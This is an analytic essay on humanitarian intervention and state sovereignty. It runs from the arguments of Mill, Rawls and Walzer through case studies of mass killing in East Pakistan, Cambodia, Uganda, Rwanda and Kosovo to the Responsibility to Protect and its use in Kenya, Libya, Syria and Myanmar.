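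A humanitarian excuse may even restrain the government that uses it. If leaders tell the public they are fighting to save civilians, they will find it harder to justify bombing those civilians or staying once the danger has passed. This did not restrain Mussolini in Ethiopia, but he controlled the press and faced no election. A humanitarian excuse could still make war more likely when a government is undecided or needs to persuade allies. The argument from pretexts therefore supports strict tests for any humanitarian exception more than it supports having no exception. Such tests could require independent evidence of mass killing and approval by a body that the intervening state does not control.

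### When outsiders are wrong about what is good

Even an honest government may intervene for a cause that turns out to be mistaken. Mill is an example. He thought that his rule of non-intervention applied only among "civilised" nations, and that "barbarians" would benefit from foreign rule until they were ready for independence. He had spent most of his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India for Britain, and had handled its correspondence about the Indian princely states. In the 1859 essay he defended its 1856 annexation of the kingdom of Awadh. He argued that because British troops had protected Awadh's rulers from revolt, Britain was responsible for their misrule and had a duty to end it. Awadh had become one of the main centres of the Indian rebellion in 1857, a year after the annexation.

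The argument about responsibility was serious, since a bad ruler is more dangerous when protected from revolt. But Mill wrongly assumed that British government was the remedy, and few people in his position would have noticed the mistake because they shared the assumption. A rule against intervention limits the damage from such errors and lets societies with different values survive, so that later generations can compare the results.

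The American philosopher John Rawls drew the line more carefully in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He argued that liberal societies should treat some non-liberal peoples, which he called "decent", as equals. A decent people does not attack its neighbours, and it respects a short list of human rights, including rights to life and personal property, freedom from slavery, and some freedom of conscience. Its government may not hold elections, but it consults the different groups in society and must answer their objections. Rawls imagined one such people in Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold high office but people of other faiths may worship freely. An "outlaw state", which wages aggressive war or violates the rights on the list, cannot claim the same toleration.

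Rawls would not let liberal governments use force or sanctions against Kazanistan. He also opposed using public funds to pay it to become more liberal, because he thought that decent peoples could reform in their own way and that a lack of respect from abroad would cause bitterness.

Many liberals, including Beitz, thought this conceded too much. Rawls had argued for decades that citizens of a liberal society should have equal liberties, and being born in Kazanistan seems a poor reason to have fewer. A Christian there who wanted to be a judge might agree with the liberals abroad. Kazanistan's rulers are as fallible as anyone else, and their subjects cannot vote them out. If we should be tolerant because anybody may be wrong, toleration ought to protect people who disagree with their own government too. Some defenders of toleration, such as the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, rely on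 a right to leave to protect these dissenters.

This disagreement concerns societies that already respect basic rights. Doubt about the best way to live is a much weaker reason to tolerate massacre than to tolerate differences among those societies. As Walzer notes, outsiders can safely assume that the victims of murder, slavery and mass expulsion condemn these acts.

### Where the defenders stop

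In a footnote, Rawls considered the extreme case of a developed society resembling the Aztecs, which does not harm its neighbours but enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of their young in its temples. He thought outsiders should first try to persuade it that it cannot take part in international cooperation on these terms. If the abuses are egregious and sanctions do not end them, Rawls would accept force, despite the society's good conduct abroad.

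Walzer reaches a similar conclusion from self-determination. He writes that slaves take no part in any process of political self-determination, so a state that holds them cannot appeal to that process on their behalf. When his critics raised apartheid South Africa, he replied that if Black South Africans were slaves in effect, force on their behalf would be as justifiable as it would be for legal slaves. He also thought they might count as a nation fighting for its liberation, since the government classed them as a separate people. The activists he had in mind were asking for economic boycotts rather than an invasion. Walzer admitted that people often describe ordinary oppression as slavery, so in practice someone has to decide when the word is accurate.

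The argument from peace has no such natural limit, because a war to end a massacre is still a war. The political theorist Robert Jackson therefore defended the rule further than Mill, Walzer or Rawls did. In *The Global Covenant* (2000), written after NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, he argued that if governments had to choose, the stability of international society, and especially the unity of the great powers, mattered much more than protecting minorities in Yugoslavia or any other country. Whether they have to choose in a given case depends on whether a rescue would bring in another great power.

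## What happened when governments killed their own people?

Twentieth-century governments killed tens of millions of unarmed people, probably more than died in battle in all the century's wars. Most of the largest massacres since 1945 stopped because the killers had finished or had changed their plans. Foreign armies ended only a few, usually while fighting for their own interests. Sovereignty helped keep outsiders away, but in some cases outsiders could have acted and did not want to.

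### How many people governments have killed

In *20th Century Democide*, the political scientist Rummel estimated that governments killed almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the roughly 38.5 million who died in battle. He counted what he called "democide", a government's intentional killing of unarmed people, whether by shooting, forced labour, deliberate famine or the bombing of cities. He later decided that China's government was responsible for the famine of 1958 to 1962, and that he had badly underestimated deaths under colonial rule. These changes added 88 million deaths, and the revised *20th Century Democide* gives a total of 262 million for the whole century.

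Rummel's total is not very firm, since it grew by half when he reconsidered two entries. His sources often disagreed widely, and his range for communist China alone ran from about 6 million to 103 million deaths. Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, complained that he almost always chose numbers skewed towards the highest guesses. But she credits him with reporting the ranges, and thinks nobody can collect unimpeachable global data on mass killing.

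Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, checked Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia and found that they rested largely on hearsay and highly biased authors. He also rejected Rummel's assumption that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. If one source reports 10,000 deaths and another reports a million, the midpoint is about half a million, even if the first source was right. Rummel published a defence, but Dulić (2004), in *A Reply to Rummel*, answered that it avoided the central issue of the quality of the sources.

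Rummel's total also includes many people killed by governments other than their own. Nazi Germany killed most of its victims in countries it had invaded, so its crimes violated other states' sovereignty more than they relied on its own. But the Soviet Union and communist China, the two largest entries in his list, killed mainly their own people. Historians who have worked in the Soviet archives estimate far fewer deaths than his Soviet figure of 62 million, though still in the millions.

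*Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) cites a more cautious estimate by the economist Charles Anderton. He found that genocide and mass killing had taken more than 84 million civilian lives since 1900, while wars between and within states had killed about 36 million combatants. The paper lists 201 episodes from 1946 to 2017 in which an armed force killed members of a political, ethnic or religious group to destroy or terrorise that group. Some of the killers were rebels, and an episode needs only 25 deaths in a year to be included, so the list contains many small massacres as well as the famous ones.

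The strictest count comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden. It records "one-sided violence", in which a government or an organised group uses armed force against civilians and kills at least 25 of them in a year. Under Pettersson's *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (2026), researchers exclude killings in custody and generally use the lower figure when they cannot tell which of two reports is more reliable.

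One-sided violence killed about 76,500 people in 2025, the most since 1994 (Uppsala University's *UCDP*, 2026) and up from 14,200 in 2024 (Rustad, *Conflict trends*, 2026). The increase was mainly due to a massacre in the Sudanese city of El Fasher, which a paramilitary alliance had captured from the army. Governments were responsible for almost 5,900 of the deaths, or about 8 percent (Rustad, 2026). At least 1,000 of these deaths were in Tanzania, where security forces attacked people protesting against a fraudulent election (UCDP, *Government of Tanzania*). Battles in conflicts involving states killed about 153,000 people in 2025.

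In 2025, war killed more people than massacres did, and most of those who massacred civilians were not governments. That is some evidence against blaming sovereignty for mass killing in general. But a government in firm control can kill civilians in prisons and camps or by withholding food, instead of attacking them in the open, and UCDP's definition would miss most of those deaths. The worst year in its records is still 1994, because Rwanda's government organised a genocide.

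### How the killing stopped

In *When states go bad*, Bellamy (2015) surveyed mass killings by states since 1945. Around half ended only when the perpetrators decided to stop, usually because they had achieved what they wanted. Foreign armed intervention was "extremely rare", so he thinks outsiders should give more thought to changing the killers' incentives and encouraging dissent among the people around them. He warns that the options that feel right may not save the most lives. Arming rebels can lead to a long civil war with more atrocities, while a deal that secures the killers' main interests might stop the killing.

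Conley and Hazlett (2021), in *How very massive atrocities end*, give more detailed figures for a smaller group of cases. They examined all 43 atrocities since 1945 in which governments or other armed groups killed at least 50,000 civilians:

- In 16 cases, the killers carried out their plan to the end.
- In another 16, they stayed in power but turned to other methods, for example because killing had become too costly or more moderate leaders had gained influence.
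- In 11, an armed opponent drove them from power.

In about three-quarters of the cases, the perpetrators were still in power when the killing stopped. Conley and Hazlett attribute only four endings mainly to foreign armed intervention, and none to neutral peacekeepers. Domestic forces inflicted most of the perpetrators' defeats, according to the World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End*. Atrocities that ended as the perpetrators planned lasted 3.9 years on average and the others 7.3 (World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology*), so a slow response may arrive too late. More encouragingly, perpetrators have changed strategy more often in recent decades and completed their plans less often.

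These figures probably understate what outsiders can do. If peacekeepers or foreign pressure stop a massacre after 2,000 deaths, it never enters a dataset that begins at 50,000. Butcher and colleagues mention East Timor in 1999, and Libya and Ivory Coast in 2011, as possible cases of genocide that outsiders thwarted.

Foreign armies ended the killing in East Pakistan, Cambodia and Uganda. African Arguments' *How Genocides End* points out that stopping the killing was not the invader's main motive in any of these cases.

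### East Pakistan, 1971

In 1971, Pakistan was two territories separated by about 1,600 kilometres of India. The Awami League, which wanted self-rule for the eastern half, had won a majority in the national election of December 1970, but the military ruler, Yahya Khan, would not let it take power. On 25 March his army began killing students, Awami League supporters and Hindus in Dhaka, the eastern capital, and then moved into the countryside. Estimates of the dead range from 26,000, in a Pakistani inquiry, to 3 million, the figure Bangladesh uses. Most independent estimates are in the hundreds of thousands. About ten million people fled to India.

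The army expelled foreign reporters at once, but the United States had a consulate in Dhaka. Its head, Archer Blood, reported a "selective genocide" within three days. On 6 April, twenty American officials sent Washington a formal dissent, which Blood endorsed. They complained that their government had chosen not to intervene, even morally, on the grounds that the conflict was "purely an internal matter of a sovereign state".

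President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had another reason to keep quiet, because Yahya was carrying their messages to China. Kissinger flew there secretly from Pakistan in July. The United States and China both continued to support Yahya.

India trained and armed Bengali guerrillas, and by November its own troops were crossing the border. Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December, and India launched a full invasion. India's ambassador told the Security Council that his country wanted to rescue the people of East Bengal, but its legal case rested mainly on self-defence and the burden of the refugees. The Soviet Union, India's ally, vetoed resolutions calling for a ceasefire.

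The matter then went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 7 December it voted 104 to 11, with 10 abstentions, for a ceasefire and for each army to withdraw to its own side of the border. Since East Pakistan was legally part of Pakistan, the resolution would have allowed the army that had carried out the massacres to stay there. India ignored the vote. Pakistan's forces in the east surrendered on 16 December, and the province became Bangladesh.

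Many of the 104 governments had minorities or breakaway regions of their own and did not want to approve an invasion that split a state in two, so the vote does not prove that they were indifferent to the victims. But the governments had shown far less urgency during the eight months of killing than in the first week of the invasion.

### Cambodia, 1975 to 1979

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, captured Cambodia's capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975 and drove the entire urban population into the countryside to farm. They executed officials of the old government, educated people, members of ethnic minorities and eventually many of their own cadres. Hunger, disease and overwork killed many more. Harff used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million dead, in a population of about 7 million, but lowered them after reading a CIA study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million. Later estimates generally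 range from 1.5 to 2 million.

Outsiders knew much less about Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge than they had about East Pakistan. The regime closed the borders, cut off the post and telephones, and admitted only a few diplomats from friendly countries, whom it kept close to their embassies. News came mostly from refugees in Thailand. François Ponchaud, a French priest who had lived in Cambodia, based a 1977 book on their accounts and the regime's broadcasts. Some Western scholars doubted the refugees, and Harff writes that several specialists seemed at first to be apologists for the regime.

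In 1978, Britain, Canada and several other governments sent evidence of atrocities in Cambodia to the UN Commission on Human Rights. The Khmer Rouge rejected the inquiry as interference in their internal affairs, and the Commission postponed its discussion until the following year. In August 1978, US Senator George McGovern, who had been a leading opponent of the Vietnam War, called for an international force to remove Pol Pot, but no government took up the idea.

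Vietnam invaded Cambodia on 25 December 1978 and took Phnom Penh within two weeks. The two countries had quarrelled over their border, and Khmer Rouge raids had killed thousands of Vietnamese villagers. Vietnam said that it was defending itself, and that Cambodian rebels had overthrown Pol Pot in a separate war. It did not claim a right to rescue Cambodians.

Few governments believed the second part. France's ambassador told the Security Council that it was extremely dangerous to hold that a detestable regime justified foreign intervention. The Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution demanding that foreign troops withdraw. China, the Khmer Rouge's main backer, attacked northern Vietnam in February.

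In September 1979, the UN General Assembly voted 71 to 35, with 34 abstentions, to let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat. The movement had killed perhaps a fifth of all Cambodians, and by then it controlled only small areas near the Thai border. Its supporters in the vote argued that accepting the new government, which Vietnam had installed, would reward an invasion. Vietnam's occupation lasted until 1989, so its critics had some grounds for calling the invasion a conquest. But some members proposed leaving the seat empty, which would have rewarded neither side. In 1982 the Khmer Rouge formed a coalition with two non-communist groups and shared the seat with them for the rest of the decade.

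### Uganda, 1971 to 1979

Idi Amin took power in Uganda in a 1971 coup. His troops first killed soldiers from rival ethnic groups, and later politicians, judges, clergy and people whose property they wanted. Estimates of the death toll range from under 100,000 to 500,000.

Amin did little to hide his abuses. In 1972 he expelled some 50,000 people of Asian descent, and in 1974 the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights group, published a report on killings by his forces. In 1975 the Organisation of African Unity, whose charter committed its members to non-interference, held its summit in Kampala and made him its chairman. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, refused to attend. His government complained that Africa was refusing to protest against crimes against Africans when African leaders were responsible. Uganda also sat on the UN Commission on Human Rights while Amin ruled.

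In October 1978, Amin's army seized a strip of Tanzania and killed many of its residents. The Tanzanians drove it out and then advanced into Uganda with a force of Ugandan exiles. Libya sent troops to help Amin, but Kampala fell in April 1979 and he fled. Nyerere said that Tanzania was punishing an attack on its territory and that removing Amin was the Ugandans' own affair. The second claim was about as implausible as Vietnam's account of events in Cambodia, since Tanzanians did most of the fighting.

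Sudan and Nigeria criticised Tanzania, but neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly condemned it, and other governments soon recognised the new rulers in Kampala. Vietnam had met a very different reaction three months earlier, when it overthrew a worse regime, also after attacks across its border. The law was the same in both cases, but Vietnam was a Soviet ally that China, the United States and most of its neighbours wanted to contain, whereas hardly anyone outside Libya wanted Amin back.

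After Amin fell, Milton Obote, the president he had overthrown in 1971, returned to power in a disputed 1980 election. In the civil war that followed, Obote's army may have killed as many civilians as Amin's had.

### Rwanda, 1994

On 6 April 1994, someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, a member of the Hutu majority. Hutu extremists took over the government and began to exterminate the Tutsi minority, along with Hutu who opposed them. Soldiers, militias and ordinary neighbours killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, and many estimates are 800,000 or higher.

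The UN already had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country, with the government's consent, to oversee a peace agreement with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mostly Tutsi rebel army. In January their Canadian commander, Roméo Dallaire, had told UN headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and a plan to kill Tutsi. He wanted to seize the weapons, but officials there replied that this went beyond his orders.

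On the second day of the killing, Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium decided to withdraw the rest of its contingent, and French and Belgian troops flew in to evacuate foreigners. Belgian soldiers had been guarding about 2,000 people at a school in Kigali, the capital. After the soldiers left on 11 April, militiamen killed most of those people. Ten days later, the Security Council voted to cut the UN force to 270. Dallaire managed to keep about 450 soldiers, who protected thousands of people.

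Political leaders also avoided calling it genocide. *Assessing the Anti-Atrocity Toolbox* (Conley-Zilkic, Brechenmacher and Sarkar, 2016) attributes this partly to a mistaken belief that the word would oblige them to respond with full military force. Ten years later, the US government described the killing in Darfur, in western Sudan, as genocide but concluded that its policy did not have to change.

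Sovereignty played only a small part in these decisions. The Council had the power to reinforce Dallaire, and no permanent member threatened to veto a rescue on the grounds that the killing was Rwanda's own affair. Eighteen American soldiers had died in a battle in Somalia six months earlier, and the United States did not want another African mission. Rwanda's government did benefit from its legal position in one respect, because it happened to hold a temporary seat on the Security Council and its ambassador could describe the massacres as a product of the civil war during the Council's discussions.

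The Council reversed itself on 17 May and authorised 5,500 troops, but governments supplied them so slowly that few arrived in time. In June it approved a French mission, which protected some Tutsi in the southwest but let many of the killers escape into Zaire. The Rwandan Patriotic Front ended the genocide in July by defeating the army, and its troops killed thousands of civilians during and after the campaign.

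### Kosovo, 1999

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, the larger of Yugoslavia's two remaining republics. About nine in ten people in Kosovo were Albanian. Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, had ended Kosovo's autonomy in 1989. When an Albanian guerrilla army grew strong enough to hold territory in 1998, Serbian forces shelled and burned villages, and some 300,000 people left their homes. Journalists and diplomats could follow much of this as it happened. In January 1999, international monitors found about 45 bodies in the village of Račak.

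The Security Council had called the situation a threat to peace but had not authorised force. The American Interest (2013) notes that NATO, the US-led military alliance, expected Russia and China to veto any resolution authorising it and went ahead without the UN. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March. Two days later, Russia asked the Council to condemn the bombing as a violation of the Charter, but only China and Namibia voted with it, and the other twelve members voted against.

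NATO governments mostly avoided claiming a general right of humanitarian intervention, although Britain argued that an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe could justify force. According to The American Interest, supporters of the war said that the UN could not be the only body entitled to approve a rescue, because a single permanent member of the Security Council could then protect any killer it chose. Opponents feared that the intervention would set a precedent for using human rights as a pretext for war.

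During the bombing, Serbian forces killed thousands of Albanians and drove about 850,000 out of the country. NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians. In June, Milošević agreed to withdraw his forces, the UN took over Kosovo's administration, and most of the refugees returned. Many Serbs and Roma then fled from Albanian revenge attacks.

An independent commission initiated by the Swedish government concluded in 2000 that the intervention was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it. The commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression. The commission wanted governments to agree on principles that would close the gap between legality and legitimacy.

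Critics could reply that this lets states that are strong enough to intervene decide for themselves whether they are justified. In the same year, the Group of 77, an organisation of more than 130 developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention. But requiring the Security Council's approval would have made protection for Kosovo's Albanians depend on the consent of Russia, which had close ties to their government.

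### How sovereignty sheltered the killers

Rummel blamed democide on unchecked power, writing that "absolute Power kills absolutely". Harff objects that power only makes mass killing possible. Saudi Arabia's rulers face few restraints, but the executions they order number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy when its security forces killed between 13,000 and 30,000 suspected supporters of a rebel movement in 1989 and 1990. Harff's research finds that governments are more likely to attempt genocide if they have an ideology that excludes some of the population, or if their leaders come from an ethnic minority. Sovereignty doesn't explain why governments start killing either, but in some of the five cases it helped them continue, in several different ways.

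**Legal objections** had diplomatic consequences for states that intervened. Vietnam spent a decade in diplomatic isolation, and India defied a large majority of the UN. India, Vietnam and Tanzania all preferred to plead self-defence, which suggests they did not expect other governments to accept a humanitarian argument. The law did not stop any of them, or NATO, but these are only the cases where intervention went ahead. A government with no border raids or refugees to complain of might have considered a rescue and decided it was not worth the trouble, and historians would find little trace of that decision.

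**Diplomatic recognition** lets a government hold a country's seat in international organisations and sign treaties, borrow money and buy weapons in the country's name. Other states normally grant it to whoever controls the territory, regardless of how they treat the people there. The Khmer Rouge kept their recognition even after they lost control of Cambodia.

**Denial of access** mattered most in Cambodia, where closed borders left outsiders arguing about whether refugees were telling the truth. Pakistan also tried to keep outsiders from learning what was happening, but it could not stop Blood's cables or hide ten million refugees. A government can refuse entry to investigators without breaking any general rule, and refusing makes every later accusation easier to dispute.

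Only some sovereign states have great-power protection. The United States and China backed Yahya, China backed the Khmer Rouge, and Russia backed Milošević. Amin had no comparable patron, and his removal caused the least protest. The veto has also helped people trying to stop a massacre. Soviet vetoes in December 1971 gave India time to defeat the Pakistani army before the Security Council could agree on a ceasefire.

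Lack of will was a separate problem. Rwanda is the clearest example, since the UN had legal authority, a force on the ground and a commander who wanted to use it. In 1978, three years after its defeat in Vietnam, the United States was very unlikely to send an army back to Indochina, even if international law had allowed it. American companies were major buyers of Ugandan coffee until Congress banned the trade in October 1978. Amin had by then been in power for more than seven years, and the ban required neither an invasion nor a UN vote. PBS's *Worse Than War* argues that governments have almost never imposed serious sanctions specifically to stop a regime from committing mass murder.

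Outsiders' reluctance to act and the killers' legal protection are hard to separate fully, because a leader who does not want to act can cite the law as a reason. Nixon would probably have supported Yahya anyway, but he could hardly have told the public that the secret channel to China mattered more than Bengali lives, so it was easier to call the massacre Pakistan's internal affair.

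## What has the Responsibility to Protect changed?

Supporters of the Responsibility to Protect (R2P) wanted to make it harder for governments to dismiss a massacre as another state's internal affair. In 2005 every member of the UN accepted that states must protect their populations from atrocity crimes, and that outsiders have a role when a state manifestly fails to do so. Governments now seldom say openly that mass killing concerns only the state where it happens, and some have set up offices to watch for warning signs. But governments never promised to use force. The Security Council has authorised force to protect people from atrocities against the will of their country's recognised government only once, in Libya.

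### From a right to intervene to a duty to protect

In 1999 and 2000, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked governments how they would respond to another Rwanda if humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. Canada and several foundations set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty to find an answer. Its twelve members consulted more than 200 people around the world and agreed unanimously on their report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001).

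Earlier arguments had mostly been about whether outsiders had a right to intervene. The commissioners asked instead what people in danger were owed, and by whom. They borrowed the idea of sovereignty as responsibility from the Sudanese diplomat Francis Deng. On this view, a state has the primary duty to protect its people. If it is unwilling or unable to prevent serious harm to them, the rule of non-intervention gives way and the duty passes to other states. Those states should try to prevent the harm, react to it if prevention fails, and help rebuild the country afterwards. The commissioners considered prevention the most important of the three.

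They set a high threshold for military force. There had to be large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing, already happening or about to happen. Genocidal intent was unnecessary, and deaths from state neglect or collapse could count. An intervention also had to meet four precautionary criteria:

- **Right intention:** the main purpose must be to stop human suffering, whatever other motives the intervening states have.
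- **Last resort:** they must have explored every peaceful option and have good grounds to believe that lesser measures would fail.
- **Proportional means:** they should use the smallest and shortest operation that would protect people.
- **Reasonable prospects:** the operation must have a fair chance of success and be unlikely to do more harm than inaction.

India in 1971 and Vietnam in 1978 might have failed the test of intention, even though their armies ended mass killing. The commissioners recognised that the test of prospects would in practice rule out attacking any permanent member of the Security Council, however badly it treated its people.

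The commissioners wanted anyone planning to intervene to ask the Security Council first. They also wanted the permanent members to agree not to veto an intervention that had majority support, unless their vital interests were at stake. If the Council still failed to act, the General Assembly could take up the matter, or a regional organisation could act and seek approval afterwards. The commissioners warned that if all this failed, concerned states might act anyway and the UN's standing might suffer. They did not say whether such action would be lawful, so they left the problem of Kosovo partly unsolved.

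### What governments accepted in 2005

The report appeared three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the war on terror largely overshadowed it, as E-International Relations' *From the ICISS Report to the 2005 World Summit* notes. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 then made many governments more suspicious of moral arguments for war. Annan nevertheless put R2P on the agenda of the 2005 World Summit, and the assembled leaders adopted a version of it in paragraphs 138 and 139 of their final document. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* reproduces both paragraphs, which differ from the commission's proposals in almost every clause about force:

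| | Commission, 2001 | World Summit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that could justify force | Large-scale loss of life, including through neglect or state collapse, or large-scale ethnic cleansing | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
| When outsiders may step in | The state is unwilling or unable to stop the harm | Peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect people |
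| What outsiders owe | A responsibility to prevent, react and rebuild | A responsibility to use peaceful means, and readiness to consider stronger action case by case |
| Tests before using force | Four precautionary criteria | None |
| Who may authorise force | The Security Council first, with fallbacks if it fails to act | The Security Council |
| The veto | Restraint unless vital interests are at stake | No mention |
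| After an intervention | A responsibility to rebuild | No equivalent |

The most important difference is that the leaders said the international community "has the responsibility" to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means, but said only that they were "prepared" to take collective action through the Security Council. The weaker wording was deliberate. Shortly before the summit, the US ambassador, John Bolton, told other governments that the United States would not accept any legal obligation on the Council to intervene.

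Annan had asked the Security Council to adopt criteria for the use of force. The United States opposed them because it did not want rules that might restrict its own decisions, while Russia, China and many developing countries feared that criteria would make intervention easier to justify. As a result, the final text gave less licence for intervention than the commission had proposed and less guidance on how to intervene well.

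The narrower list of harms mattered in May 2008, when a cyclone killed well over 100,000 people in Myanmar and the ruling generals obstructed foreign aid. France's foreign minister suggested invoking R2P to deliver aid without their consent. The commissioners had included natural disasters that a government would not or could not cope with, but the list that leaders adopted in 2005 left them out. Other governments and UN officials rejected the suggestion, and the generals eventually let in more aid after regional diplomacy.

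The UN describes the two paragraphs as a political commitment that rests on older legal obligations, such as those in the Genocide Convention. At the General Assembly's first debate on the subject, Nicaragua's delegate stressed the absence of any binding commitment, according to the United Nations' *Delegates Weigh Legal Merits of Responsibility to Protect Concept* (2009). A government that ignores a massacre abroad therefore breaks no new law. But the leaders of all the UN's members accepted the duty to protect their own populations, without a vote and without reservations about particular kinds of regime.

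### The three pillars

In 2009 Ban Ki-moon, Annan's successor, turned the paragraphs into a programme in the United Nations' *Implementing the responsibility to protect*. He arranged them as three pillars:

1. Each state must protect its own population from the four crimes and from incitement to them.
2. Other states should help it do so, for example by training police or mediating disputes.
3. If it manifestly fails, they should respond in a timely and decisive way, using anything from diplomacy to force authorised by the Security Council.

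Ban did not intend these to be followed in order, since outsiders might need to respond quickly while still offering help. A policy brief from the Stanley Center says that governments too often neglect assistance and wait until a state has failed.

Most governments find assistance easier to accept than coercion because assistance depends on the host's consent. More than sixty have appointed an official, called a focal point, to coordinate their work on R2P, and more than a dozen have created national bodies to prevent atrocities, according to the Group of Friends of the Responsibility to Protect's *Statement on behalf of the Group of Friends* (2026). But a focal point may have no budget and little influence over a president who wants to attack a minority.

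### Kenya, 2007 to 2008

Supporters of R2P often cite Kenya as its first success. After a disputed presidential election in December 2007, police and rival groups, divided largely along ethnic lines, killed more than 1,100 people and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes. The African Union sent a team of mediators under Annan, who had left the UN. The United States and European governments backed him by threatening to withhold aid and visas. After about five weeks of talks, President Mwai Kibaki agreed to share power with his rival, Raila Odinga, and the worst of the violence ended.

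Annan later said he had seen the crisis through the lens of R2P, but the mediation may not have depended on the 2005 commitment. Uganda and Rwanda relied on Kenya's port and roads, and Western governments had long treated Kenya as an ally, so they had other reasons to stop its collapse. Both leaders also wanted office, and a deal could give each of them a share of power. Mediators would have had much less to offer a government whose main aim was to exterminate a minority.

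### Libya, 2011

In February 2011, Libyan security forces fired on protesters, and an armed revolt soon took control of much of the east. Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled since 1969, promised to hunt down his opponents house by house. The Security Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. As Gaddafi's army approached Benghazi, the rebels' main city, the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone.

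On 17 March, the Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but excluded a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, including all three African members, and none voted against. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. Gaddafi had quarrelled with most Arab governments and had no great-power patron, so he was about as isolated as Amin had been in 1979.

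French, British and American aircraft stopped the advance on Benghazi within days, and NATO then took command. In April the leaders of the three countries wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. NATO kept bombing his forces as the rebels advanced, and France and Qatar supplied the rebels with weapons. The African Union proposed a ceasefire and negotiations, but the rebels refused any plan that left Gaddafi in place, and NATO did not press them to accept one. Tripoli fell in August. In October, NATO aircraft hit a convoy carrying Gaddafi as he fled, and rebels captured and killed him.

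NATO governments argued that civilians would be in danger as long as Gaddafi could order attacks on them. This argument had some merit, because an army that had retreated from Benghazi could have returned. But by the same reasoning, almost any mandate to protect people from their government would become a mandate to overthrow it. The argument is also hard to reconcile with NATO's help for rebels attacking Gaddafi's home town of Sirte, where many civilians supported him.

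Russia, China, India, Brazil and South Africa complained that NATO had exceeded its mandate. In November, Brazil proposed "responsibility while protecting", under which the Council would agree on criteria before authorising force and then monitor how states used it. Much of this resembled what the 2005 summit had dropped. Western governments worried that close supervision would make operations unworkable, and Brazil did not pursue the proposal for long.

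The intervening governments did little to help rebuild Libya, and by 2014 the country was in a second civil war. Whether the intervention saved lives overall depends partly on how many people Gaddafi's forces would otherwise have killed, which is disputed. The political effect was clearer, because governments that had abstained in March could now argue that a vote to protect civilians might lead to regime change.

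### Syria and Myanmar

Syria's government had also been shooting protesters since the spring of 2011. In October, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that condemned the killing and raised the possibility of sanctions but did not authorize force. Russia's ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. Russia went on to veto more than a dozen drafts on Syria, often joined by China. The war killed more than 300,000 civilians in its first ten years, by the UN's estimate, and President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

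Russia probably had reasons besides Libya to veto resolutions on Syria. Assad bought Russian weapons and let the Russian navy use the port of Tartus. Russia and China had also vetoed resolutions on repression in Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, before the bombing of Libya. The votes of governments with less at stake in Syria are better evidence of Libya's effect. India and South Africa abstained in October 2011, when the anger over Libya was fresh, but voted for the next draft in February 2012, which Russia and China also vetoed. Distrust after Libya may have lost the first draft some votes, but it cannot fully explain the vetoes.

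The Council did take some action on Syria. In 2013 it required Assad to give up his chemical weapons, though inspectors later found that he had not given up all of them. In 2014 it allowed UN aid convoys to cross certain borders without his consent.

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began killing and expelling the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and about 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. The Council issued a statement but no resolution, so the generals had faced little collective punishment by the time they seized full power in a 2021 coup and turned on the majority. After the coup, some protesters carried signs reading "R2P", apparently hoping for a rescue. The Council adopted its first resolution on the crisis in December 2022, demanding an end to the violence but imposing no arms embargo.

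The junta failed to take over Myanmar's UN seat, so its opponents have a platform that Pol Pot's victims in Cambodia lacked in the 1980s. In July 2026 the country's delegate, who opposes the junta, told the General Assembly that the junta had killed more than 8,100 people since the coup. He asked for binding measures from the Security Council and a halt to sales of arms and jet fuel, but he had no power to compel either.

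### Who supports it now, and who objects

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called R2P an "unfulfilled promise" in a speech marking its twentieth anniversary. He said a survey for his annual report had found strong support for R2P among member states, but responses to atrocities were often late, inconsistent or distorted by double standards (Guterres (2025), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly*). Many speakers in that year's debate also accused governments of hypocrisy, according to IPS's *A Growing Gap between Principle and Implementation* (2025).

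The UN Secretary-General's 2026 report concentrates on prevention. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the UN Secretary-General's 2026 Report on R2P* (2026) explains that he wants governments to treat atrocities somewhat as they treat disease, by monitoring constantly and acting early to reduce risk. He recommends independent courts, protection for minorities, action against hate speech and more focal points. These measures might help a government that wants to prevent atrocities, but they are less useful against one that is planning them.

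The General Assembly debated the report on 6 July 2026. Fifty states and two regional organisations spoke on behalf of 89 countries, and most supported R2P, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026). The objectors agreed with each other on little besides their opposition to R2P.

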